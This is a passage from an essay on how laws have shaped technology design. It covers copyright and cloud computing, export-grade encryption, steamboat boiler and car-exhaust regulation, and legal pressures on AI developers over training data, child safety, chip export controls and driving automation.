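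Wu doubts that many laws are this easy to design around. Copyright was unusually easy to evade because enforcing it depended on suing a few businesses and most people saw nothing wrong with copying at home. In a 2000 survey, 78% of people who downloaded music did not consider it stealing. Those weaknesses explain why file sharing spread so widely. They are less relevant to Cablevision and Aereo, which were single companies that anyone could sue and had read the statute closely.

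### Did the Cablevision ruling attract investment?

Lerner and Rafert studied whether the 2008 Cablevision decision affected cloud computing, in which companies store data and run software for customers on remote computers. Investors in these companies had reason to worry, because customers' files might include pirated films and record companies had already sued Napster's investors. Those investors settled in 2006 and 2007 for more than $100 million in total, by one estimate. Investors told Lerner and Rafert that the Cablevision decision had encouraged them to back cloud firms.

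The study covers 243 cloud companies that received venture capital. It uses difference-in-differences to compare investment from 2006 to 2010 in the United States and the European Union, where the ruling had no force. To allow for market swings, the main analysis measures cloud investment as a share of all venture investment in information technology. After the ruling, that share rose by about 2.6 percentage points more in the United States than in Europe. Lerner and Rafert calculate that this amounts to $728 million of additional American investment over two and a half years. Other versions of the analysis gave higher figures, up to about $1.3 billion.

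Several checks support a link with the ruling. The ruling seems to have surprised investors, because shares in 25 listed companies with cloud businesses rose by 1.2% to 1.4% more than expected over two days. Investment increased in firms that store customers' files, which had the most to gain, but not significantly in firms that sell ready-made software. It increased more in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the ruling was binding, than in other states. Internet companies in general saw no such rise.

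The size of the effect is much less certain. American cloud investment averaged $131 million a quarter before the ruling and $184.7 million afterwards. Over ten quarters, that is an increase of $537 million, which is less than even the lowest estimate of the ruling's effect. The estimates can be right only if investment would have fallen without the ruling. The $728 million estimate implies a fall of about 15%, which is believable during a financial crisis. The $1.3 billion estimate implies a fall of more than half, which is hard to believe when Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all expanding in the cloud. The comparison with Europe is also weak, because European cloud firms received only about $7 million a quarter before the ruling, so one or two deals could change the trend.

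Courts in France and Germany ruled the other way. Wizzgo, a French online video recorder, opened in May 2008 and closed after a Paris court ordered it to pay more than €440,000 that November. German courts began ruling against similar services in 2006, and in 2009 the country's highest civil court indicated that such services might need the broadcasters' permission. Lerner and Rafert estimate that these rulings reduced cloud investment by about $2 million a quarter in France and $0.5 million a quarter in Germany.

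These reductions are only relative to the rest of the European Union, because neither country had any venture investment in cloud firms in the years just before its ruling. French investment then rose to an average of $0.45 million a quarter, and German investment stayed at zero until the end of 2008. Slower growth than elsewhere in Europe is consistent with a legal deterrent but also with many other explanations.

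The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include technology companies that benefit from narrower copyright, helped fund the study, as did Harvard Business School and a research network in Toulouse. Lerner and Rafert say they cannot tell whether the ruling was good for society, because they did not measure its effect on film and television production or on investment by large companies.

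Cloud computing existed before August 2008 and would have grown without Cablevision, so the study is better evidence that the ruling affected when and where investors put their money. It also suggests that companies can more easily show investors that a product is lawful when the legal test depends on design rather than intent, because they know exactly which features are lawful.

### Export-grade encryption

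The United States has also used design limits to weaken a technology on purpose. In the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a military export because its intelligence agencies wanted to read foreign communications. Companies could generally export software with encryption keys of up to 40 bits, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a weaker 40-bit version for everyone else.

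A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A computer that tried a billion a second would get through them all in 18 minutes, but would need about 10²² years to try every 128-bit key. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, broke one of Netscape's 40-bit messages in eight days using the spare time of about 120 computers. Many Americans also used the weak version meant for foreigners, because Netscape made people show they were entitled to the strong one before downloading it.

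The evidence that law shaped this design is unusually direct. Netscape was already selling stronger encryption, and engineers put the word "EXPORT" in the technical names of the weak settings. The rule also influenced how all websites worked. Servers had to communicate with browsers that had either strong or weak encryption, so engineers built the weak settings into the standard software for secure connections. Chipmakers have since designed products to fit under the limits in American export controls on AI chips.

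The government relaxed most of its controls in 2000, but much of the old code stayed in use. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker on the same network as a victim could intercept the browser's request for a secure connection and change it to a request for export-grade encryption. Many servers still accepted such requests and replied with a 512-bit key, the old export limit for the encryption used to start a connection. Because of a bug, several browsers accepted this weak key, which they had not requested. The attacker could then break the key with about $100 of rented computing power and read the traffic.

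About a third of the websites with valid security certificates were vulnerable at first, including the National Security Agency's, an agency the export rules were meant to help. In May 2015 another team published Logjam, an attack on a different set of export-grade keys, which worked against about 8% of the million most popular websites. Browser makers and website operators then began to remove the old settings, fifteen years after the government had stopped requiring them.

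## Rules that prescribe a design or a result: steamboat boilers and car exhausts

The encryption export rules deliberately weakened a technology. More often, governments tell engineers what to build or what result to reach because they want a machine to be safer or cleaner and do not expect lawsuits to achieve that. Steamboats on the Mississippi, the Ohio and other western rivers allow a rare comparison of the two approaches, because Congress relied mainly on liability in 1838 and mainly on direct requirements in 1852 for much the same boats.

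### Blaming the owner

In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. That July, Congress passed the first federal safety regulation. If a boiler exploded, courts were to presume that the owner had been negligent unless the owner could show otherwise. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced manslaughter charges. The Act also required regular inspections but did not specify what inspectors should check. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and boat owners paid them $5 per inspection, so an owner could choose a lenient one.

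Boiler explosions continued. The figures below cover those on the western rivers and come from multiplying the accident rates by the traffic estimates in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
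|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 (before the first Act) | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–52 (first Act) | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60 (second Act) | 47 | 578 | 2 | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the first Act, of 1838, after allowing for the long-term trend in safety, the age of the fleet and crowding. Travel became much safer per mile after 1838, but risk had already been falling over the long term, and the boats of 1831 and 1832 had been about as safe as those of the 1840s.

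One reason is that most owners were individuals or small partnerships without much money. Suppose an owner was worth $20,000, of which $15,000 was the boat. If an explosion destroyed the boat, 50 victims would have had $5,000 to share, or $100 each, and few would have thought that worth a lawsuit. The owner would have lost the $15,000 even without the Act, since insurers had stopped covering boiler explosions by 1842. The Act therefore gave owners little more reason to be careful.

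The presumption also gave victims only limited help. American courts generally gave relatives no claim for a death until states began to pass statutes on the subject in the 1840s, so the families of many of the dead could not sue. The presumption also changed less than it seemed to, because courts already held passenger carriers to a strict standard. Federal prosecutors brought only 18 criminal cases in the Act's first ten years. They won nine convictions, and the government later cancelled some or all of the penalty in six of them.

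The threat of damages also relies on people knowing what care to take, as the heater maker knew about the tip-over switch. Steamboat engineers did not know why boilers burst. Some believed that water inside an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. Between 1831 and 1836 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, used a federal grant to blow up test boilers in a quarry, and it disproved this and several other theories. But it printed only 500 separate copies of its report.

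Most steamboat explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The fires kept burning, the water level fell, and the exposed metal weakened. Congress understood this no better than the crews did, and in 1838 it made the problem worse by ordering them to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which let out still more water as steam.

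### Telling the owner what to do

By 1852 Congress had better advice, and it set 110 pounds per square inch as the highest working pressure for a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch iron. Pressure pulls the wall of a cylindrical boiler apart with a stress equal to the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. At the legal limit that comes to 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25 = 9,240 pounds per square inch. A boiler 48 inches across, of the same iron, would reach that stress at about 96 pounds, so inspectors had to give it a lower limit.

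Every year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split during the test instead of exploding. The Act also required pumps that kept the boilers full while the boat was stopped, and iron plates stamped with the maker's name and the quality of the metal. Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach, and anyone who deliberately weighed down a valve risked 18 months in prison. Engineers and pilots needed licences, which inspectors could revoke. The president chose nine supervising inspectors, who received a salary instead of fees from the owners.

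In their main analysis, Langlois and colleagues estimate that the Act cut explosions per mile to about 65% below the level expected from the earlier trend and the state of the fleet. The rate was lower in every year from 1853 to 1860 than in the safest year before the Act. The timing also suggests that the Act caused the drop, because they found no significant drop when they tested 1848 and 1850 as imaginary dates for the law.

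The comparison is between years, not between regulated and unregulated boats, so other changes around 1852 could have contributed to the fall in deaths. Contemporary counts also overstated the fall. The Treasury reported 1,571 deaths on the western rivers in the five years before the Act and 315 in the five years after. The earlier figure came from newspapers, which often reported far more deaths than inspectors later confirmed. The table's sources give about 900 and 230 deaths from explosions for the same periods, while traffic grew by almost half.

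In a 1966 article, "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power", the historian John Burke argued that with these laws Americans stopped trusting owners' self-interest and accepted federal regulation. Langlois and colleagues reply that the boats had already been getting steadily safer. Extending the earlier trend, they calculate that without the 1852 Act there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860. The actual rate was 2.2 in both years. On these figures, the Act made travel as safe in 1853 as it would otherwise have become only after 1860.

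Several of the improvements came into wide use shortly before the Act: steam-driven pumps that worked while a boat was docked, glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends. The Act mostly made careless owners adopt what careful owners already used. It seems to have prompted invention in one field, steam gauges, which it required. Inventors received about 30 patents for steam gauges between 1850 and 1860 and almost none before.

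Langlois and colleagues suggest that federally funded research may have done more for safety than the rules did, but their own tests give this little support. In 1849 the government reprinted 10,000 copies of long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings, but the rate did not drop significantly until Congress made the findings compulsory.

The inspectors also had failures. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how engineers resisted a safety device they had to work with, the Evans patent safety guard, which the Treasury had introduced. Enforcement was also uneven. *Scientific American* complained in *Mississippi Explosions* that, after three quiet years, western boats were regaining their reputation as "floating coffins". In 1865 the *Sultana*, carrying several times as many people as its certificate allowed, exploded and killed more than 1,500.

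Western boat owners had wanted the inspection system changed, partly so that the government would pay for it, and Congress dropped the 1838 presumption of negligence at their request. The presumption had rarely cost them anything, and in exchange for its removal they accepted inspections that could take a boat out of service.

### A limit that no car on sale could meet

The 1852 Act required equipment that the best boats already had. A technology-forcing standard is a legal requirement that no product on the market yet meets, and the Clean Air Act of 1970 contained the best-known example. It required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide to 90% below the levels of 1970 models by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides to 90% below the levels of 1971 models by the 1976 model year. A company could owe a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car that failed to comply.

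Liability could not have made car exhaust cleaner. A person with asthma in Los Angeles could not show which of several million cars had made it worse, so no victims recovered damages. Buyers were not going to demand clean exhausts either. The historian Ann Johnson recounts in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that individual customers would not choose to pay more for a cleaner car. He concluded that government had to shape the market, but he urged engineers to oppose any hard limit, because he expected innovation to change what was feasible.

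Congress set hard limits anyway, and then it and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeatedly postponed them.

| Pollutant | Limit implied by the 1970 Act (grams per mile) | Original model year | National limit for 1975 cars | Model year in which the original limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 15 | 1981, with some exceptions |
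| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 3.1 | 1994 |

In 1972 the EPA refused to give carmakers an extra year to meet the exhaust limits. They sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court told the agency to reconsider, partly because a mistaken refusal could have shut down much of the industry. The EPA then granted the year but set interim limits, with tighter ones in California. Congress allowed more time in 1974, after the oil embargo. In 1975 the EPA postponed the limits again, fearing that the new exhaust equipment would give off sulphuric acid. In 1977, when carmakers were about to start building models that would have broken the law, Congress postponed the deadlines once more and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides to 1.0 gram per mile.

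Most new American cars had a catalytic converter by 1975. In the converter, exhaust passes through a ceramic block or a bed of pellets coated with platinum and similar metals, which help leftover fuel and carbon monoxide burn into water and carbon dioxide. General Motors fitted converters to nearly all its 1975 cars, including those sold outside California, because the converters let its engineers retune engines for better mileage, which earlier pollution controls had reduced.

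Lead ruins a converter by coating its metals, and almost all American petrol contained lead. In January 1973 the EPA ordered larger filling stations to sell an unleaded grade by July 1974, and carmakers gave the new cars filler openings too narrow for the nozzles of leaded pumps. A rule about smog thus helped remove lead from the air. No carmaker could have arranged the switch to unleaded petrol alone, since a car that needs it is of little use if few stations sell that fuel.

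Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove. A converter removes them by taking away their oxygen, but it needs spare oxygen to burn the other two pollutants. One converter can do both jobs only if the engine burns close to 14.7 pounds of air for each pound of fuel. A carburettor could not hold that ratio, so engineers put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and used a computer to control the fuel. Volvo sold the first such cars in California in the 1977 model year, and the system became standard in the United States when the 1981 limits took effect. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson 2016), a report for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, describes the eventual result as "a computer with an engine and wheels". Congress had not asked for this in 1970. The limits specified what could come out of the tailpipe and left the means to the engineers,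 so Honda could meet the original 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no converter.

### How much of it existed already?

A determinist can reply that Congress demanded something engineers were about to produce anyway. Eugene Houdry, a French-born engineer, was selling catalytic converters for forklift trucks in the 1950s. In 1964 California approved four exhaust devices made by outside suppliers, which triggered a state law requiring controls on new cars. The carmakers had said they could not be ready before the 1967 models, but they met the requirement on 1966 models by changing their engines. So the chemistry was old, and at least some of the expertise was ready.

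The catalytic converter had been ready for years, but carmakers had not used it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of agreeing not to compete over pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. The 1970 Clean Air Act created a market for the converter. It also created problems that nobody had yet needed to solve, such as making a converter last 50,000 miles on the road.

Volkswagen, Ford and Volvo sold cars with converters in the United States while selling similar cars without them in Europe, where leaded petrol remained the norm. Some governments, including West Germany's, offered tax breaks for converters from the mid-1980s, but most new European cars lacked them until European limits effectively required them in 1993. The companies had the same knowledge in both places, so the eighteen-year gap is hard to attribute to anything but law and fuel. Europe did eventually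 adopt converters, as a determinist can point out, but it did so through another law, which was easier to pass because American drivers had already tried the equipment.

Patents suggest that the standards also affected invention. Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010), in *Forcing technological change*, combined patents with technical papers, interviews and learning curves, which track how costs fall as production grows. They found that the strict standards forced innovation and influenced its direction. Component suppliers were important inventors in the 1970s, and the carmakers gradually took the lead. *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), a later patent study of standards enacted between 1970 and 1998, finds that both suppliers and carmakers introduced more advanced controls. Every company that sold cars in the United States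 faced the same federal limits, so these studies have no unregulated group for comparison and rely on how well the timing and content of the inventions match the rules. Together with the European delay, that match is strong evidence that law changed when cleaner cars arrived and what was in them.

### When forcing works

The car standards had advantages that many rules lack. An inspector could run a car through a fixed test and measure its emissions in grams per mile, whereas the steamboat inspectors of 1838 had no standard to apply. Four American companies made most of the cars, so the EPA had few firms to watch. But a small group can also agree to do nothing, as the Justice Department suspected the carmakers of doing. Suppliers therefore mattered, because a company that makes converters profits from a strict limit and has a strong reason to prove that carmakers can meet it.

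Companies had also begun research before the deadline because they saw the rule coming. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, similarly found that both regulation and the expectation of it stimulated invention in equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power-plant smoke, and that regulation did more than public spending on research.

The penalty was so large that it was hard to enforce. A company that sold a million failing cars could have owed $10 billion, far more than any carmaker could pay, and everyone knew that the government would hesitate to close a large employer. Suppose that meeting a deadline takes $100 million of research. If missing it brings a $10 billion fine with a 0.5% chance of enforcement, the expected fine is $50 million, and a company that cares only about profit will wait. If the fine is $300 million with a 50% chance of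 enforcement, the expected fine is $150 million, and the company will do the research. The interim limits of 1973 were effective for a similar reason. They were lenient enough for the EPA to enforce, and California's were still strict enough to get converters into cars.

Companies learned from each postponement that lobbying could substitute for engineering, and any that had spent money to be on time were penalised. But enforcing the original deadlines would not always have been better. The nitrogen oxide limit of 1976 came before the sensors and computers that made it practical, and enforcing it might have produced cars that ran badly and made the public want the whole law repealed. A safety rule provoked a similar reaction. The government approved a system on 1974 models that kept the engine from starting until the front-seat occupants had fastened their seat belts, and drivers hated it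 so much that Congress banned the requirement within the year.

A target can also be too far ahead of the technology for any deadline to help. In 1990 California required emission-free cars to make up 2% of the largest carmakers' sales there in 1998 and 10% in 2003. Only battery cars could qualify, and their batteries were heavy, expensive and short-lived. General Motors leased out about a thousand electric cars, but in 1996 the state dropped the quota for 1998.

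Measurable targets carry a further risk, because a company can design a product to pass the test without meeting the target in ordinary use. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and to run their pollution controls fully only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides. They passed their laboratory tests for years before researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving two of them with measuring equipment on board.

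## What law has already changed in AI systems

Developers have changed their AI systems because of copyright, injury law, export controls and traffic law, all of which applied to AI before legislatures began writing AI statutes. Some changes affect the model, the trained network whose behaviour depends on its data and the chips that process them. Others affect the product around the model, such as its sign-up page, filters and warnings, or the places and customers a company will serve. A company can rewrite a sign-up page in days, but training a new model takes months, so a law that changes many products may change the models very little.

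### Books for training

Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. American copyright law permits some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, first got its books from pirated collections. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists 196,640 books from the Books3 collection in early 2021, at least five million from the pirate site Library Genesis that June, and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February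 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project. Turvey sent publishers an email or two about licences, let the conversations lapse, and bought printed books in bulk. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, six months after Turvey's hiring, and Alsup ruled in June 2025, so neither the suit nor the ruling can have caused the switch. The expectation of legal trouble probably did, since authors had been suing other AI developers since 2023 and Anthropic cited legal reasons in its own documents. A workable alternative existed, because Anthropic had been using it. The case therefore meets all three conditions for saying that law shaped a technology, at least for the source of the books.

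Alsup held that training on books was fair use. He held the same for scanning books that Anthropic had bought, because each digital copy replaced a paper one without adding to the number of copies. He ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. Destroying the paper copies helped Anthropic's case, much as making separate recordings for each customer had helped Cablevision's. But slicing a book apart is also a quick way to scan it, and the order does not establish that Anthropic destroyed books to satisfy copyright law. In an internal planning document, Anthropic called the scanning "Project Panama" and wrote that it did not want the work known, according to a *Washington Post* article excerpted by Price (2026), in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*.

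Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train* (2026). The statutory minimum of $750 a work would have come to about $360 million, and the maximum for wilful infringement to about $72 billion. According to the *Post*, Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars to buy and cut up millions of printed books, which suggests something like $10 a book. Each pirated book on the settlement list cost it roughly 300 times as much. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, and some authors and publishers who opted out are still suing, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

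The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the two large pirate libraries, but lets it keep its scans and does not require it to withdraw or retrain any model. The agreement covers only past conduct and grants no licence for future training. In it, Anthropic states that it did not train any of its commercially released language models on any part of the two libraries. That statement does not cover Books3, and Alsup found that Anthropic had trained various models on portions of all three collections. It is therefore unclear how much pirated text any public version of Claude was trained on. Anthropic replaced pirated books with bought ones, often of the same titles, so the law may have changed what the data cost without much changing what the models learned.

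Meta made the opposite choice under the same law. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but the talks stalled in spring 2023 and Mark Zuckerberg approved the use of unlicensed books, according to Publishers Weekly. In June 2025, two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) explains that he treated the downloading as part of the training instead of judging it separately. Under his approach, training on pirated books can be lawful. The difference between Meta's and Anthropic's conduct shows that the law does not put the same pressure on every company. When nobody knows how courts will rule, a company's willingness to take risks may matter as much as the rule.

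Chhabria's ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* was a narrow victory for Meta. He objected to Alsup's comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write, because one person with a model can produce a flood of competing works. He thought authors would often win with better evidence of harm to their market than the plaintiffs in his case had brought.

That part of the test can discourage developers from paying for licences. If an established market for training licences exists, training without one deprives authors of income, which counts against fair use. The US Copyright Office reasoned this way in a May 2025 report that Mass Law Blog's *Reddit v. Anthropic* summarises. In messages disclosed in the lawsuit, a Meta employee warned colleagues that licensing even a single book would weaken the company's fair-use argument. OpenAI and Google have nevertheless bought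 access to Reddit users' posts, reportedly for tens of millions of dollars a year. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly collecting posts without paying, relying on contract law and other state-law claims because its users own the copyright in what they write. Reddit notifies paying customers when a user deletes a post, so a licence can also change what data a developer keeps.

A lawsuit shut down one AI product. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to train a legal search engine on Westlaw, a database owned by Thomson Reuters. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters refused a licence, so Ross bought legal questions and answers that another company had based on Westlaw's headnotes. Headnotes summarise points of law in court opinions. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross closed its platform in 2021, blaming the cost of the case,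 and lost its appeal only in September 2026, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports. As with Craigslist's personal ads, the legal threat closed the service long before a final judgment.

The Third Circuit's decision, the first by a US appeals court on copyright and AI training, held that the headnotes were protected by copyright and rejected the fair-use defence. The court also stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI and called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling as a disservice to fair use. The suit affected who sold AI legal research but did not keep it off the market, since Thomson Reuters now sells it.

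Copyright has also given developers a reason to control what their models put out. Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed software between Claude and its users that kept infringing text from reaching them, and that the authors alleged no infringing output. He wrote that the case would have been different if they had. In a separate suit by music publishers, Anthropic agreed in January 2025 to maintain its existing safeguards against reproducing song lyrics. These filters change the product, but the underlying model may still have memorised the text.

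Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, in Britain. It dropped its main claim about training during the 2025 trial because it could not show that the training had happened there. This gives developers a reason to train abroad, though no public record shows that Stability chose its location for that purpose.

### Chatbots and children

Lawsuits over harm to children have produced faster and more visible changes, but the suits came alongside press coverage, official inquiries and new statutes, often within the same few weeks.

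| Date | Lawsuit, report or law | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son | Announces model changes for minors and reminders that the characters are not people, on the same day |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
| August 2025 | Reuters publishes internal Meta rules that permitted romantic chats with children | Meta says it is training its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers |
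| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, 16, sue OpenAI over his suicide | OpenAI promises parental controls that day and launches them on September 29 |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies, and parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces that it will estimate users' ages |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots, and two senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 |

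Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters, announced new safety features in October 2024, on the same day as a lawsuit over the death of a child who had used it and an accompanying *New York Times* article. The company had known about the death for months, so it probably timed the announcement for the lawsuit and the article. It could not have built the features in a few hours, so the suit is better evidence of why it announced them then than of why it began work on them.

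The decision to exclude minors a year later was much more costly to the business. By then, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, had let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including product liability, and had declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the First Amendment. Her May 2025 ruling raised the damages Character.AI could expect. The company attributed its decision to news reports and questions from regulators and did not mention the lawsuits. That omission proves little, because a defendant is unlikely to announce that a lawsuit had shown its product to be dangerous. California's law did not require the ban either. It obliges operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine, have a procedure for suicidal messages, and remind known minors to take breaks. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle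 with Garcia and other families.

OpenAI released parental controls just over a month after the Raine suit. Parents could link their accounts to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI said the work was under way before the suit, which is plausible given the speed. In August, after news stories about users with delusions but before the Raines sued, it had added reminders to take breaks. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also had unusual power over OpenAI, because it needed them not to oppose its corporate restructuring. In September 2025 they wrote to the company about the deaths of young users.

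OpenAI's age-estimation system, which it began to deploy widely in January 2026, guesses from a person's behaviour whether they are under 18 and applies stricter settings if so. Law was one motive, but OpenAI had also said that it wanted to allow erotic conversations for adults, which required identifying them. Social media companies were developing similar systems under pressure from Australian and British law.

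A damaging Reuters article and the senators' inquiry that followed were enough to make Meta change, even though no family had sued it over such a chatbot death. This sort of change therefore doesn't require a lawsuit, although Meta was already defending other suits over children's safety and had reason to expect more.

The clearest evidence that law can change a chatbot comes from Italy. In March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT did not check whether users were children. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later with a page where Italian users had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. It also gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. These changes can be traced to the order because OpenAI made them afterward to get back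 into Italy, and the same product was available elsewhere without the new page. But users could pass the age check by clicking a button, so it changed the form of the product more than it protected children.

Changes to the models are harder to attribute to law. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, a GPT-5 update prepared with more than 170 clinicians had cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive mental-health conversations by 65–80%. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine case and several other lawsuits, from ChatGPT, giving as its reason that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The lawsuits gave OpenAI another reason to withdraw the model, but no public document shows how much they influenced the decision.

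State governments have since sued too. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Florida sued OpenAI in June. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI says its protections for young people lead the industry. The parental controls, age limits and age estimation came before these suits, so the suits can explain them only to the extent that companies expected to be sued.

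### Export controls and the design of DeepSeek's models

Export controls offer better evidence about models themselves, because engineers have published technical accounts of what they did with the chips they could buy.

In October 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that both calculated above a set speed and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, could exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second. Nvidia made a version for China, the H800, which did AI calculations as fast as the H100 but exchanged data at only 400. A year later the government dropped the data-exchange condition and judged chips on their computing power, so the H800 needed a licence too.

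DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a 2025 paper by its engineers, attributes the H800's slower links to regulatory compliance and explains how the team worked around them.

No single chip can hold such a model, so engineers divide the work. One method, tensor parallelism, splits each calculation among several chips, which must constantly exchange partial results. A transfer that takes one second between H100s takes 2.25 seconds between H800s. DeepSeek's engineers write that they avoided tensor parallelism in training because the links made it inefficient. Instead, they gave successive layers of the model to different groups of chips and scheduled the work so that each chip could calculate while its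 data were in transit. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication.

DeepSeek's choice meets all three conditions. The export controls came first, companies with better chips had an alternative (Meta used tensor parallelism to train its largest Llama 3.1 model on H100s in 2024), and DeepSeek's engineers recorded their reason. The controls therefore changed how DeepSeek trained its model.

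It is less clear that American export controls changed the model itself. V3 is a mixture of experts, a network in which only a few of many specialised parts process each piece of text. Each expert layer has 256 experts, and eight of them process any given word or word fragment. DeepSeek divided the 256 into eight groups, put each group on its own server, and restricted each word or fragment to experts on at most four servers. This restriction is part of the model, because it limits which experts can work together. But it reduces traffic between servers, whereas the American rule had slowed the links inside a server. Companies with H100s faced the same bottleneck between servers, so DeepSeek might well have adopted the restriction anyway.

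The popular claim that export controls made DeepSeek efficient is only partly supported. Google researchers had developed mixtures of experts years earlier, and a cheaper model is useful whatever chips a company has. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's difficulty was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Scarce chips plausibly made efficiency more urgent. Measuring the effect would require comparing DeepSeek with a similar Chinese laboratory that had unrestricted access to chips, and there was none.

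The controls have also pushed DeepSeek towards Chinese hardware. In August 2025 it said it had changed the number format in its V3.1 model to suit the next generation of domestic chips. The *Financial Times* reported that month that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei's chips to run the model. By December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Running a finished model needs less communication between chips than training one, so it is easier to move to Chinese hardware.

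After the United States reopened sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. A Chinese developer that uses Huawei chips may therefore be responding to a shortage of American chips, to Chinese policy or to Huawei's progress. American controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market, but they cannot explain why the switch to Chinese chips continued after the United States began allowing some sales again.

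### Who is legally the driver

Carmakers grade driving automation on a scale from the engineering body SAE. A Level 2 system steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and is legally the driver. A Level 3 system drives by itself in certain conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway, and the human may look away until the system signals them to take over. The same cameras and software can serve either level, so when a company claims a level, it is partly deciding who is responsible for the driving.

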